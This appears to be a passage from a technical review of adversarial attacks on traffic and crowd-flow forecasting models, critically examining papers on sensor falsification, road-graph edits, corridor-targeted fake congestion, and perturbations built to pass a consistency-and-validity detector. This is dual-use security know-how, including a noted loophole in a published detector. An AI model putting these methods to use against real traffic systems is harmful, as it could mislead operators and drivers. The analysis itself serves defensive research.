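The index $i$ now counts the steps, and $\mathcal{H}'$ contains the altered readings and the unaltered road graph. As in ordinary PGD, $\alpha$ is the step size and clip is the projection. Multiplying by $S_t$ sets the gradient to zero at sensors not chosen for the attack, so their readings never change. Liu and colleagues call this spatiotemporal projected gradient descent, or STPGD. After the last step, the attacker subtracts the estimated readings from the altered ones and adds the difference to the real readings.

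The linear predictor from the FGSM example illustrates both steps. It applies weights of 0.9 and −0.3 to one sensor's current and earlier speeds (60 and 62 km/h) and 0.4 to the current speed at the next sensor downstream (55 km/h), which gives a forecast of 57.4 km/h. With a surrogate label of 56, the gradient is 2 × 1.4 × (0.9, −0.3, 0.4) = (2.52, −0.84, 1.12). ReLU sets the −0.84 to zero, so the first sensor scores 2.52 and the downstream sensor 1.12.

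An attacker who can falsify only one sensor picks the first. With a budget of 3 km/h, its readings become 63 and 59, and the forecast rises by 3.6 km/h to 61.0. Attacking both sensors shifts the forecast by 4.8 km/h.

If the surrogate label is 59 instead, all the signs flip. The downstream sensor scores zero, even though lowering its reading would still increase the error.

### An error that tripled

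Liu and colleagues test the attack on PEMS-BAY and METR-LA. They train on the first 70% of each record, tune on the next 10% and attack the final 20%. The main target is Graph WaveNet, which combines a given road graph with links it learns from the data. The attacker alters 10% of the sensors. Speeds are on a scale from 0 to 1, the budget is 0.5, and PGD takes five steps of 0.1.

A budget of 0.5 is half the speed range, so if recorded speeds run from 0 to 80 mph, a victim sensor's reading can change by up to 40 mph. Liu and colleagues describe their constraint as imperceptible to humans, which is hard to accept for a highway sensor that reports 25 mph when traffic flows at 65. The two limits also don't keep a sensor's successive readings smooth or consistent with those of its neighbours.

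On PEMS-BAY, the attack raised the mean absolute error from 1.975 to 6.1329, averaged over all sensors, including those the attacker left alone. The weekly average that Li and colleagues tested had an error of 2.88 on this dataset and would have given an operator far more accurate predictions than the attacked model.

Liu and colleagues summarise the result as a performance degradation of 67.8%, which a reader could easily take to mean that the error rose by 67.8%, to about 3.3. They define the error measure but give no formula for degradation. The figure matches the rise divided by the error under attack:

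$$\frac{6.1329 - 1.975}{6.1329} = 0.678$$

The error rose by 211% relative to the original error, so it more than tripled. The same calculation reproduces the 68.65% and 56.67% they report for white-box and black-box access. By this measure, a tenfold increase in error counts as 90% degradation, and no attack can reach 100%.

The damage also spread well beyond the altered sensors. Forecasts under attack differed from the original forecasts by an average of 5.16 mph across all sensors. If only the forecasts for the altered tenth had changed, they would have had to shift by about 52 mph on average.

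The attack had less effect on METR-LA, where its strongest version raised the error by 25%, from 6.35 to 7.94. But the starting error of 6.35 is strangely high. Li and colleagues obtained 4.16 from the weekly average on the same data, though the two groups may treat missing readings differently. An attack has less accuracy to reduce when the forecaster is already this inaccurate, so the smaller rise is weak evidence that the Los Angeles network is more robust.

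### Why the true future adds so little

| Attacker's access on PEMS-BAY | MAE without attack | MAE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| White-box: model and true future speeds | 2.03 | 6.47 |
| Grey-box: model and surrogate labels | 1.98 | 6.13 |
| Black-box: a different model as surrogate | 1.98 | 4.56 |

For the black-box test, Liu and colleagues computed the perturbation on STAWNET, another graph forecaster, and applied it to Graph WaveNet, whose error still more than doubled. A year earlier, Zhu and colleagues had instead queried the target model.

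Knowing the true future raises the error under attack only from 6.13 to 6.47, whereas in the linear example a wrong guess about the future halved the effect. The size of the budget probably explains the difference. In the example, a budget of 3 km/h let the attacker shift the forecast by 4.8 km/h, three times its original error of 1.6 km/h. A budget of 30 km/h would shift it by 48 km/h, giving an error of 49.6 km/h after a right guess and 46.4 km/h after a wrong one. When the shift is much larger than the original error, its direction has little effect on the final error. Surrogate labels would matter more in an attack small enough to escape notice.

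Liu and colleagues also varied the budget from 0% to 90% of the speed range. The damage grew and then fell slightly, and they suggest that clipping reduces the variety of the perturbations. The step size may more simply explain why the damage stopped growing. Five steps of 0.1 can't move a reading by more than 0.5, so with the other settings at their defaults, a larger budget only adds noise to the surrogate labels.

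### How much the choice of sensors matters

Liu and colleagues compared their ranking with random choice and with three rules that use only the road graph, which an attacker can apply with just a road map. The first rule picks the sensors with the most links (degree). The second picks those that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between other sensors (betweenness centrality). The third uses PageRank, a score developed for web pages, which here is high for a sensor whose neighbours also score highly.

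They report that their attack beats the PGD versions of these rules by at least 15.8% on PEMS-BAY. Most of that advantage, however, comes from how the attack perturbs the sensors and not from which ones it picks. The comparison methods apply ordinary PGD noise to the chosen sensors, whereas STPGD takes the victim set into account at every step. Two of the paper's experiments together separate the effects, with these errors under attack:

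| Perturbation method | Random sensors | Most salient sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| STPGD | 5.90 | 6.13 |

With STPGD, falsifying random sensors raises the error 94% as much as falsifying the salient ones. With ordinary PGD, salient sensors raise it less than random ones do. The gap was also small in the white-box test, where every selection rule used STPGD. The error was 6.15 to 6.17 for random choice and the three graph rules, and 6.47 for saliency. Guarding only the most salient sensors would therefore have done little to protect Graph WaveNet, since falsifying almost any 10% of the sensors is enough for a serious attack.

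Other forecasters respond differently. The next table gives errors on PEMS-BAY under grey-box access. The first two attack columns use ordinary PGD and the last uses STPGD, so the last column again mixes the two effects.

| Forecaster | No attack | Random sensors | Best graph rule | Saliency with STPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 4.99 | 5.16 (centrality) | 6.13 |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 5.79 | 9.61 (PageRank) | 9.34 |
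| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.26 (PageRank) | 5.26 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.47 | 5.65 (centrality) | 14.96 |

The choice of sensors makes no visible difference on ASTGCN but a large one on STGCN. On STGCN, however, PageRank picks slightly more damaging sensors than the gradients do, without any access to the model. The full method clearly succeeds only on MTGNN, where it raises the error to seven times the original. MTGNN learns its own links between sensors, so a map may not reliably show which sensors it relies on. But Graph WaveNet also learns links and shows no such effect.

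The full method's advantage over ordinary PGD on random sensors also depends on the forecast horizon. For Graph WaveNet's 15-minute forecasts, ordinary PGD on random sensors raised the error to 3.61 and the full method raised it to 3.60. For 30-minute forecasts, the errors were 3.43 and 4.66. The advantage shrinks as the attacker gains control of more sensors.

The forecasting models in these tests date from 2018 to 2021, so the results reflect what was known in 2022. They support the claim that large changes to the readings from a tenth of the sensors ruin the forecasts of several graph models. The evidence that saliency identifies the most damaging sensors to falsify is much weaker.

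An attacker who has tampered with 32 roadside detectors can't switch to 32 others an hour later. Following a ranking that changes over time therefore requires control of more than 10% of the sensors, or access to the point where all the readings are collected.

### A theorem that limits very little

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far an attack can move the forecast:

$$\lVert Z^{(L)} - Z'^{(L)} \rVert_2^2 \le (\lambda \beta C)^{2L} \, \varepsilon^2 \, \eta$$

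$Z^{(L)}$ and $Z'^{(L)}$ are the outputs of the last of the forecaster's $L$ layers for the true and altered readings, respectively. $\lambda$ bounds the size of the weights in every layer. $\beta$ bounds how much the activation function, the nonlinear function at the end of each layer, can enlarge a difference. $C$ is the largest number of neighbours any sensor has. The limit grows in proportion to the number of victims and to the square of the budget, and exponentially with the number of layers.

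Putting in numbers for PEMS-BAY shows how loose it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues count 2,369 links among the 325 sensors in *ADVERSPARSE*, a study of attacks on the road graph itself. That averages 7.3 per sensor, so $C$ is at least 8. Let $\lambda$ and $\beta$ be 1 and $\eta$ be 32. In the proof, $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the whole hour's change at one victim. Twelve readings that each move by 0.5 give $\varepsilon^2 = 12 \times 0.25 = 3$, so $\varepsilon^2\eta = 96$.

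The theorem's limit is 64 × 96 = 6,144 for one layer, about 393,000 for two and about 25 million for three. The output has only 325 × 12 = 3,900 numbers, so if each stays between 0 and 1, the squared change can't exceed 3,900. All three limits are higher than that, so with these values the theorem doesn't rule out any possible change in the forecasts.

The measured change is far smaller. Under the grey-box attack, the root mean square change in the forecasts was 9.7 mph. If speeds span 80 mph, that is 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the squared changes over 3,900 forecasts add up to about 57.

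The bound is loose mostly because one step in the proof counts each neighbour at full weight. A forecaster that averages over eight neighbours gives each a weight of about one eighth. If every sensor had exactly $C$ neighbours with weight $1/C$, the factor $C^{2L}$ would disappear, and the limit would be 96 for any number of layers. Real networks have unequal links and larger or smaller weights, so 96 isn't a safe limit for them. A useful bound would therefore have to take the link weights into account.

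Even a tight bound of this kind would not show that an attack works, because it only sets an upper limit on the damage. It gives the same value for any set of $\eta$ sensors, so it can't justify the saliency ranking. It also limits the change in the forecast rather than the error against the true traffic. The proof covers stacked graph layers whose link weights stay fixed when the readings change. In models with attention, such as ASTGCN, the weights depend on the readings, so an attacker can change them too.

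### Falsifying a single sensor

A year earlier, Fuqiang Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) had tried to disrupt graph forecasters through just one node. Their spatially focused attack also begins with a substitute for the unknown future, which they call inverse estimation. They then search for the weakest node with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and varies them to produce the next. They score the candidates with a universal attack, which applies a general perturbation instead of computing a new one for every input. After choosing a node, they solve a separate optimisation problem to find the actual perturbation there.

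Choosing one victim sensor is far simpler than choosing 32. PEMS-BAY has only 325 candidates, and an attacker with a copy of the model could test them all, so the genetic search's only real advantage is that it needs fewer evaluations. Attacking a single victim is also more realistic, since tampering with one detector or compromising one roadside unit would be enough. However, the effect has to travel through the graph to reach distant sensors, and an operator who doubts the reading can ignore that sensor.

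### Changing the links instead of the readings

A graph forecaster also takes in a list of which sensors are close to one another, and some researchers attack that list. Li, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that built the diffusion forecaster) remove links from the graph that Graph WaveNet receives. Their attack replaces the matrix of links $A$ with

$$A - (A - I) \circ \Delta, \qquad \Delta_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}, \quad \lVert \Delta \rVert_0 \le l$$

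An entry of 1 in $\Delta$ deletes the corresponding link, $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and $l$ is the maximum number of deletions. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ prevents the deletion of each sensor's link to itself.

Gradient descent needs continuous values, but a link is either present or absent, so Li, Zhang and colleagues alternate between two versions of $\Delta$. They improve a continuous version by gradient descent, round it to the nearest matrix of zeros and ones with at most $l$ ones, and use the difference between the two to correct the next iteration. They stop when the two versions match.

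Removing the 10% of links chosen by the attack raised the error for forecasts an hour ahead by only about 3%, from 1.570 to 1.611 on PEMS-BAY and from 3.049 to 3.143 on METR-LA. Random deletions raised it to 1.582 and 3.088, so the attack does find more important links. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that Graph WaveNet's learned links can't make up for the missing ones. However, such a small increase after the loss of some 236 well-chosen links on PEMS-BAY suggests that the model still compensates for most of the loss.

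Ran, Liu and colleagues, in *Ants* (2024), report much larger effects. Their attack can add links as well as remove them, and it can use a different graph at each time step. It first computes the gradient for every possible link at each step, flips the most sensitive ones as a trial, and selects the time steps where this raises the error most. It then treats the links at those steps as continuous numbers, adjusts them by gradient descent and rounds them again. At first, the rounding flips only links with strong evidence for a change, but it becomes more permissive if the attack is not yet succeeding. As with the surrogate labels above, the attack uses the model's own forecast in place of the unknown future values.

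Without an attack, three forecasters had errors between 17 and 24 on two Californian traffic flow datasets. The attack added 18 to 23, roughly doubling the errors. Changes that Ran and colleagues computed on a simplified substitute model still added 12 to 19.

Ran and colleagues allow changes to at most 1% of the links in up to 30% of the time steps, but their formula takes the 1% from all possible pairs of sensors, about $N^2/2$ for $N$ sensors. In a network the size of PEMS-BAY, that would permit 528 changes per time step, more than a fifth of its 2,369 actual links. Added links may also do more harm than missing ones, because they bring in readings from unrelated roads. The two studies use different forecasters and data, so their results can't show whether this is true.

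A more basic objection is that an attacker may be unable to edit the graph. Liu and colleagues leave it unaltered because they regard it as part of the model, which may have learned it during training. Li, Zhang and colleagues compare a deleted link to a traffic jam on an important road, but a jam changes the speeds that sensors report, not the stored distances between them. Ran and colleagues assume that the attacker hijacks the connection between the sensors and the server. In a system that calculates links from road distances, like that of Li, Yu and colleagues, the sensors send only readings over that connection. An attacker who controlled it could falsify the speeds directly.

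To edit a stored graph, an attacker would need access to the operator's computers, and with that access they could sabotage the system in simpler ways. The threat is more realistic for systems that rebuild their graph from incoming data, such as by linking sensors with similar recent readings, because false readings could then create false links. Neither study tests this kind of attack.

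## Attacks on one corridor that imitate congestion

An attacker who wants navigation apps to steer traffic away from one stretch of motorway needs the model to forecast speeds that are too low on that stretch. A higher average error across 325 sensors doesn't help. Qingzhao Zhang starts from this point in the July 2026 preprint that supplied the roughness measure above, and argues that earlier tests gave the attacker too much reach and measured the damage with the wrong metric.

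### Five limits on the attacker

Zhang's attacker has limited knowledge of the model, can alter only a few sensors and can see only some of the others. The attacker wants to falsify the forecast for a target corridor (five connected sensors in the tests) while leaving the rest of the network largely unaffected. The false readings also have to look like real traffic.

The criticism that these attacks assume too much access applies best to the 2022 attack by Fan Liu and colleagues, which falsified a tenth of all sensors. It applies less well to two studies from 2021. Zhu and colleagues only queried the target model, and they limited the total number of links at the victim nodes. Their usual limit of 50 links covers three or four average sensors in Los Angeles. In *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) altered the readings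 of a single sensor by at most 15 km/h, because speeds in their data often vary by that much.

| Limit | Zhu and colleagues | Fuqiang Liu and colleagues | Fan Liu and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Queries only | The model | The model | Limited, possibly a surrogate model |
| Sensors altered | A few, scattered | One | 10% | A corridor and its surroundings |
| Sensors seen | All | All | All | Some |
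| Goal | Whole network | Whole network | Whole network | One corridor |
| Permitted values | From zero to 1.5 times the true reading | Within 15 km/h of it | Within half the speed range | Shaped like congestion |

Zhu and colleagues tried to create what they call virtual congestion by pushing predicted speeds down. Their formula gives each sensor an importance weight, which an attacker could set to zero everywhere except on one route, but Zhu and colleagues set every weight to one. Zhang mainly adds the local goal, the partial view of the network and the requirement that false readings be consistent with one another.

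Zhu and colleagues found that a false reading has little effect more than two links away. An attacker targeting one corridor therefore needs to alter sensors that are next to each other, rather than the widely spread sensors needed to disrupt predictions across a whole network.

### Building a false slowdown

The attacker first invents a target, a series of low speeds that the model should predict for the corridor. The attack then searches for false readings $Z$ that bring the forecast close to this target and still look like traffic. In outline, it minimises

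$$D\big(f(Z)_C,\; y^{\text{low}}\big) + \lambda_1 R_{\text{few}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{sp}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{tm}}$$

Here $f(Z)_C$ is the forecast for the corridor $C$, $y^{\text{low}}$ is the invented target and $D$ measures the gap between them. The other three terms are penalties with weights $\lambda$. The attacker supplies the target, so the method needs neither the true future values nor a surrogate label.

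The sparsity penalty $R_{\text{few}}$ discourages widespread changes. The spatial penalty $R_{\text{sp}}$ compares each reading with the average of its neighbours, as mentioned earlier. Suppose a long row of sensors reports 65 mph and the attacker sets five in the middle to 25 mph. At each end of the false jam, the last slow sensor has neighbours at 25 and 65 mph, which average 45 mph, so its gap is 20 mph. The first fast sensor also has a gap of 20 mph, so the four gaps add up to 80 mph.

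If the attacker also sets the next sensor on each side to 45 mph, the total falls to 40, because the speed now changes in two smaller steps. Zhang's attack spreads beyond the corridor in this way, to the surrounding sensors one link away. The sparsity penalty discourages this, since every extra sensor adds to the number of changes.

The temporal penalty $R_{\text{tm}}$ is the roughness sum from the discussion of plausibility. A drop from 65 to 25 mph in one five-minute step adds 80 to the penalty for each sensor, while the same drop spread over four steps of 10 mph adds only 20. A false jam therefore has a smaller penalty if it forms and clears gradually.

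Real jams often don't develop smoothly. After a crash, speeds can collapse within minutes, and the tail of a queue can be a sharp boundary between moving and standing traffic. The penalties favour readings that are smoother than much real congestion, and Zhang's own detector, covered in the section on defences, uses excessive smoothness as one of its clues. The penalties also don't include any law of traffic flow, such as the relation between speed and the number of passing vehicles. This matters for PeMS-D4, a dataset of vehicle counts from Californian freeways, where a low count may mean a jam or an empty road.

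### Guessing what the other sensors report

To reconstruct the readings that the attacker can't see, Zhang uses the road graph. Laplacian interpolation keeps the visible readings fixed and chooses the unseen ones to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between sensors $i$ and $j$. At the minimum, each unseen reading equals the weighted average of its neighbours, including neighbours that are unseen themselves. If sensors A, B, C and D stand in a row with equal links, and the attacker sees 60 mph at A and 30 mph at D, the method puts B at 50 and C at 40 mph.

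A simpler method averages only the visible neighbours, which would give 60 mph at B and 30 at C. Filling the gaps with zeros would make traffic appear stopped at B and C but moving on either side. Zhang found that both kinds of interpolation work better than zeros, and that attacks do more damage when the attacker sees more of the network. Interpolation would miss a queue that has formed between B and C but hasn't reached D, because the queue wouldn't show up in any visible reading.

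### Results on five forecasters

Zhang tested Graph WaveNet, STGCN, the diffusion forecaster of Li and colleagues (DCRNN), and the attention-based models STTN and STAGGCN. The datasets were METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, with speeds in mph, and PeMS-D4, with vehicles per five minutes at 307 sensors. The attacks were ordinary PGD, with 30 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.5, and the congestion-shaped attack, with 40 steps. Each cell below gives the mean absolute error on the corridor without an attack, under PGD, and under the congestion-shaped attack.

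| Forecaster | METR-LA (mph) | PEMS-BAY (mph) | PeMS-D4 (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 4.0 / 8.8 / 30.5 | 1.9 / 6.1 / 41.1 | 6.2 / 28.4 / 61.5 |
| STGCN | 5.9 / 27.0 / 29.7 | 2.1 / 8.2 / 47.3 | 7.1 / 90.5 / 64.8 |
| DCRNN | 3.8 / 26.4 / 41.2 | 2.0 / 29.0 / 56.5 | 6.2 / 152.7 / 102.5 |
| STTN | 4.7 / 10.3 / 29.3 | 2.1 / 5.5 / 40.2 | 6.5 / 35.6 / 36.9 |
| STAGGCN | 6.5 / 14.4 / 105.0 | 2.1 / 6.7 / 76.4 | 6.3 / 85.1 / 137.2 |

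PGD at least doubled the corridor error in every case. Zhang describes the congestion-shaped attack as stronger still, and it was in 13 of the 15 cases. The exceptions were STGCN and DCRNN on PeMS-D4, where it raised the error less than PGD did. On PEMS-BAY, it raised the error much more than PGD did for every model.

The results show that requiring coherent readings doesn't necessarily protect a forecaster if the attacker can make large changes. We can't conclude from them that realistic readings mislead a forecaster more than unrealistic ones of the same size, because the congestion-shaped attack has no cap on its changes, takes ten more steps and also alters the halo.

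Zhang identifies DCRNN as the model most vulnerable to PGD, perhaps because its errors carry over from one forecast step to the next. Under the congestion-shaped attack, STAGGCN has the largest error on all three datasets, so a ranking of models under one attack doesn't hold under the other.

Zhang also reports that every attack does more damage on PeMS-D4 because its sensors have fewer neighbours to correct a false reading. *Graph-based Multi-ODE Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting* (2023) lists only 340 links for PeMS-D4, compared with 1,515 for METR-LA and 2,369 for PEMS-BAY. The error ratios are also consistent with Zhang's report, since PGD multiplies Graph WaveNet's error by 4.6 on PeMS-D4 and by 2.2 on METR-LA.

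However, those ratios depend on very low starting errors. *Because Every Sensor Is Unique, so Is Every Pair* (2023) gives errors of 18 to 29 vehicles for nine neural forecasters on the same dataset, while Zhang's models start at 6 to 7. Zhang's errors may be lower because the corridor carries little traffic.

The same paper gives each dataset's standard deviation, so the rises in error can be compared without depending on the starting error. In standard deviations, PGD raised Graph WaveNet's error by 0.14 on PeMS-D4, 0.24 on METR-LA and 0.44 on PEMS-BAY. PeMS-D4 had the smallest rise for all five forecasters except STAGGCN. These ratios are therefore not enough to support the claim that sparse graphs amplify attacks.

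### How the average hides the damage

If an attack raises the error at $k$ of $n$ sensors by $\Delta$ and leaves the others unchanged, the network-wide mean rises by $k\Delta/n$. For STGCN on METR-LA, PGD raised the corridor error from 5.9 to 27.0 mph:

$$\frac{5}{207} \times (27.0 - 5.9) = 0.51 \text{ mph}$$

STGCN's usual error on this dataset is 1.7 mph larger for forecasts an hour ahead than for forecasts 15 minutes ahead, so a rise of 0.51 mph would be easy to overlook. Zhang likewise finds that the network-wide error barely changes. The true rise can be larger, because false readings also affect forecasts at nearby sensors.

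The single-sensor attack of 2021 shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. It raised STGCN's average percentage error on a Californian network of 200 sensors by 15.2% of its original value, but the error rose by more than 30% at 17 of those sensors. A robustness study needs to report both the average error and the error on the worst corridor, because the average doesn't show how unevenly the damage is spread and the worst corridor alone doesn't show whether an attack is broad.

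Forecast error on the attacked corridor is easy to measure separately in an experiment, where the true speeds are on file. But an operator has to check forecasts against later readings, which come from the same falsified sensors. If the sensors keep reporting 25 mph, a forecast of 25 mph looks accurate, and even a separate error figure for that corridor stays low. Only an independent source, such as a camera or GPS data from passing cars, would expose the falsified readings.

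### Does the attacker need the model to choose sensors?

Zhang attacked Graph WaveNet and STGCN through four different choices of sensors. One was the five sensors with the highest degree, which an attacker can identify from a road map. The table gives the error under attack, in mph.

| Forecaster and dataset | Random | Highest degree | Connected corridor | Highest saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
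| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 8.4 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 7.0 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| STGCN, METR-LA | 29.7 | 40.2 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Choosing sensors by degree did the most damage in three of the four settings and the least in the fourth, where random choice did the most. Zhang concludes that security can't depend on keeping the model secret, because attackers are limited by how many sensors they can reach and observe.

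The gaps are small next to other variation in the results. STGCN's corridor error on METR-LA is 38.3 mph in this comparison and 27.0 mph in the main test, a difference six times as large as the gap between degree and saliency. The results support the claim that saliency brings no reliable advantage, which fits what Fan Liu and colleagues found on Graph WaveNet, but they don't establish that degree is a good guide.

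In the single-sensor study, by contrast, altering the best-connected sensor raised STGCN's average error by only 4.5%, compared with 15.2% for the sensor that the full search found. Fuqiang Liu and colleagues suggest that correct readings from a well-connected sensor's many neighbours offset the false one. They aimed to cause network-wide damage by altering one sensor, so both findings can be true. When five high-degree sensors are altered, some of the neighbours' readings may be false as well.

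A local attacker also has less freedom to choose a target than the table implies, because someone who wants to divert traffic from a given road has to attack that road, whatever its degree.

### Speeds that no road has

STAGGCN's error of 105.0 mph on METR-LA can't come from believable forecasts, because no error can exceed 80 mph if true and predicted speeds both lie between 0 and 80 mph. The average speed in this dataset is 53.7 mph, so an attack that lowers the forecasts by 105.0 mph would make the model predict about −51 mph on a typical stretch of road. On PEMS-BAY, where the average is 62.6 mph, an error of 76.4 mph in the same direction would mean a forecast of about −14 mph.

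A one-line check for negative speeds would catch both results. Replacing those speeds with zero would still leave a false standstill, but an operator could instead reject the forecast and use the historical average that Li and colleagues tested, which has an error of 4.16 mph on METR-LA. The check would not catch the other eight results on speed data. For example, Graph WaveNet's error of 41.1 mph on PEMS-BAY corresponds to a forecast of roughly 21 mph, which is a normal speed in a traffic jam.

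Impossible outputs also raise doubts about whether the false readings were possible. All three plausibility penalties compare readings with one another or count changes, so none of them stops every sensor in a corridor from reporting −20 mph for an hour. But a network can produce absurd outputs from valid inputs that are unlike its training data, so the errors alone don't prove that the false readings left the sensors' range. In Zhang's freeway example, the false readings were well within that range, at 58.6 mph. Repeating the main test with every false reading clipped to between 0 and 80 mph would show whether the errors depend on out-of-range values.

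The PGD results have a similar problem with units. A budget of 0.5 mph would be too small to do this damage, so the figure almost certainly refers to rescaled data. If speeds are scaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the tests by Fan Liu and colleagues, 0.5 is half the range, or about 40 mph. Many forecasting studies instead divide by the standard deviation, which would make 0.5 about 10 mph on METR-LA, 5 mph on PEMS-BAY and 79 vehicles on PeMS-D4.

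The choice changes what the results mean. DCRNN's error of 29.0 mph on PEMS-BAY would be alarming if no reading had moved by more than 5 mph, since the model would have magnified the change about sixfold. If readings had moved by 40 mph, the same error would be unremarkable, and Graph WaveNet's error of 6.1 mph would look like considerable resistance to the attack.

The number of victims is also uncertain, because the size of the halo depends on the graph. A sensor on METR-LA has about seven links. Five connected sensors with seven links each could have as few as 3 outside neighbours, if they all share them, or as many as 27. The attacker would then control between 8 and 32 of the 207 sensors, and 32 is more than the tenth that Fan Liu and colleagues assumed. On PeMS-D4, where each sensor has about two neighbours, a row of five would need only two more sensors.

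The figures for the congestion-shaped attack also assume white-box access, and so drop the first of the five limits. Zhang chose this assumption to avoid overstating how well the defences work. Attacks computed on a surrogate model still raised the corridor error, but by less. All the results come from one preprint and from recorded data, and Zhang reports repeat runs with different random seeds for only three of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The case for measuring error locally follows from the arithmetic of averages, so it doesn't depend on these results.

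## Crowd-flow grids: perturbations that keep inflow and outflow consistent

Zhang's congestion-shaped attack makes false speeds roughly consistent with neighbouring readings, but no equation determines exactly what one sensor must report when another reports 25 mph. Crowd-flow data must follow a stricter rule, because a person who leaves one part of a city has to enter another.

Crowd-flow prediction divides a city into square cells and forecasts how many people or vehicles will enter and leave each one. Zhang, Zheng and Qi (2016), in *Deep Spatio-Temporal Residual Networks for Citywide Crowd Flows Prediction*, count an arrival (inflow) when consecutive positions in a recorded trajectory go from outside a cell to inside it, and a departure (outflow) when they go from inside to outside. They mention a stampede that killed 36 people at Shanghai's 2015 New Year celebrations as the kind of disaster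 a forecast could help prevent by giving authorities time to control traffic, send warnings or evacuate people.

Their TaxiBJ dataset covers more than 34,000 Beijing taxis in four periods between 2013 and 2016. The grid has 32 × 32 cells, so each half hour has 1,024 inflow values and 1,024 outflow values. Their model, ST-ResNet, treats inflow and outflow like the colour channels of an image and repeatedly combines each cell with the cells around it. Its root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) is 16.69 taxis, compared with 57.69 when the prediction is the historical average for the same time of the week.

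Because the input resembles an image, FGSM and PGD work on it without modification. Ali and colleagues found that both can push the forecasts of crowd-flow models towards a target the attacker chooses. However, the altered tables usually describe movements that can't have happened.

### A forgery in three cells

Suppose a city has only three cells, A, B and C, in a row. In half an hour, 30 people walk from A to B, 5 from B to A, 20 from B to C and 10 from C to B. An attacker who may change each number by up to 8 finds that the gradient is positive for every inflow and negative for every outflow.

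| Cell | True inflow / outflow | Each number changed separately | Matched changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 30 | 13 / 22 | 5 / 36 |
| B | 40 / 25 | 48 / 17 | 48 / 25 |
| C | 20 / 10 | 28 / 2 | 20 / 12 |
| Total | 65 / 65 | 89 / 41 | 73 / 73 |

When the attacker changes inflow and outflow separately, 48 people enter B, although only 24 left A and C. Across the city, 89 people arrive and 41 depart. In the last column, the attacker still adds 8 arrivals at B but also adds 6 departures from A and 2 from C, so everyone who enters B has left somewhere else.

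Successive inputs can also contradict each other, as overlapping windows of sensor readings can. After a PGD attack, the same half hour might have 48 arrivals at B in one input and 32 in the next.

### The consistency and validity check

Ali and colleagues test for both kinds of contradiction with a detector they call CaV-detect. Its consistency test is the comparison of overlapping inputs described earlier. Its validity test requires two inequalities for every cell $p$:

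$$\text{in}(p) \le \sum_{q \in A(p)} \text{out}(q), \qquad \text{out}(p) \le \sum_{q \in A(p)} \text{in}(q)$$

$A(p)$ contains the 24 other cells in the 5 × 5 square centred on $p$. It extends two cells in each direction to allow for fast vehicles. Cells are about a kilometre wide and taxis record their position about once a minute, so a taxi travelling above 60 km/h can cross a whole cell between two records.

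These inequalities allow large perturbations. If every cell in a busy district has 40 arrivals and 40 departures, a cell's 24 neighbours have 960 departures in total, so an attacker could raise that cell's inflow from 40 to 960 without breaking the rule. The test is stricter on the quiet edges of a city, where the 24 neighbours may have only a few departures in total, and one cell that breaks the rule is enough to reject the whole input.

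Exact conservation would be much harder to satisfy. *Estimating People Flows to Better Count Them in Crowded Scenes* (2019), which counts people in video, requires the number at each location to equal those who stayed plus those who walked in from neighbouring locations. A detector can't apply this equation directly to TaxiBJ, which gives only the totals for each cell, not how many taxis stayed or where the others went. It could still compare total arrivals with total departures across the city, allowing for taxis that cross the edge of the grid, and this would expose the 89 arrivals and 41 departures in the example.

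The validity test may be even weaker in practice. The formula printed by Ali and colleagues subtracts the right side of each inequality from the left, adds the two results and flags the cell only if the sum is positive. At B, the separate changes give 48 − 24 = 24 for inflow and 17 − 41 = −24 for outflow, so the sum is zero and the forgery passes. Raising every inflow and lowering every outflow by the same amount never changes this sum. If their software follows the printed formula, testing each inequality separately would be a simple improvement.

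### Computing departures from arrivals

The attack that Ali and colleagues designed to pass both tests is called CVPR, for "consistent, valid and physically realisable". (In the 2024 journal version, the name is CVP.) The attacker chooses only the false arrivals $\delta_{\text{in}}$ and computes the false departures from them:

$$\delta_{\text{out}}(q) = \sum_{p \in A(q)} w_{p \to q}\, \delta_{\text{in}}(p), \qquad \sum_{q \in A(p)} w_{p \to q} = 1$$

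Here $w_{p \to q}$ is the share of the extra arrivals at $p$ that the attacker attributes to cell $q$. In the three-cell example, the attacker attributes 0.75 of B's 8 extra arrivals to A and 0.25 to C, so A has 6 extra departures and C has 2.

The search starts with no false arrivals and equal shares. At each step, it computes how changes to the false arrivals and the shares would affect the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target, then adjusts both slightly to reduce that distance. It then clips the false arrivals to the budget and recalculates the departures.

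If the attacker only adds people, the false flows satisfy both inequalities on their own. Adding them to genuine flows that also satisfy the inequalities gives a valid total, so the attack needs no penalty for invalid inputs. If some of the changes are negative, the total may not be valid, because reducing one cell's arrivals can remove departures that would account for another cell's false arrivals.

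With the published settings, the attack barely changes the shares. The numbers that determine them start at −5 and can move by at most five times the budget in total, or 0.5 for the largest budget of 0.1. After the method applies the sigmoid function and rescales the results, no neighbour's share of a cell's extra arrivals exceeds about 10.5%, compared with 4.2% for an equal split. The false departures at a cell are therefore close to an average of the false arrivals around it.

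To pass the consistency test, the attacker uses a universal perturbation, a single set of changes applied to every half hour in the input and to every later input. Changes that vary over time could also pass, but Ali and colleagues keep the changes constant because an attacker with real devices would otherwise have to keep moving the devices or switching them on and off.

### What the detector accepts

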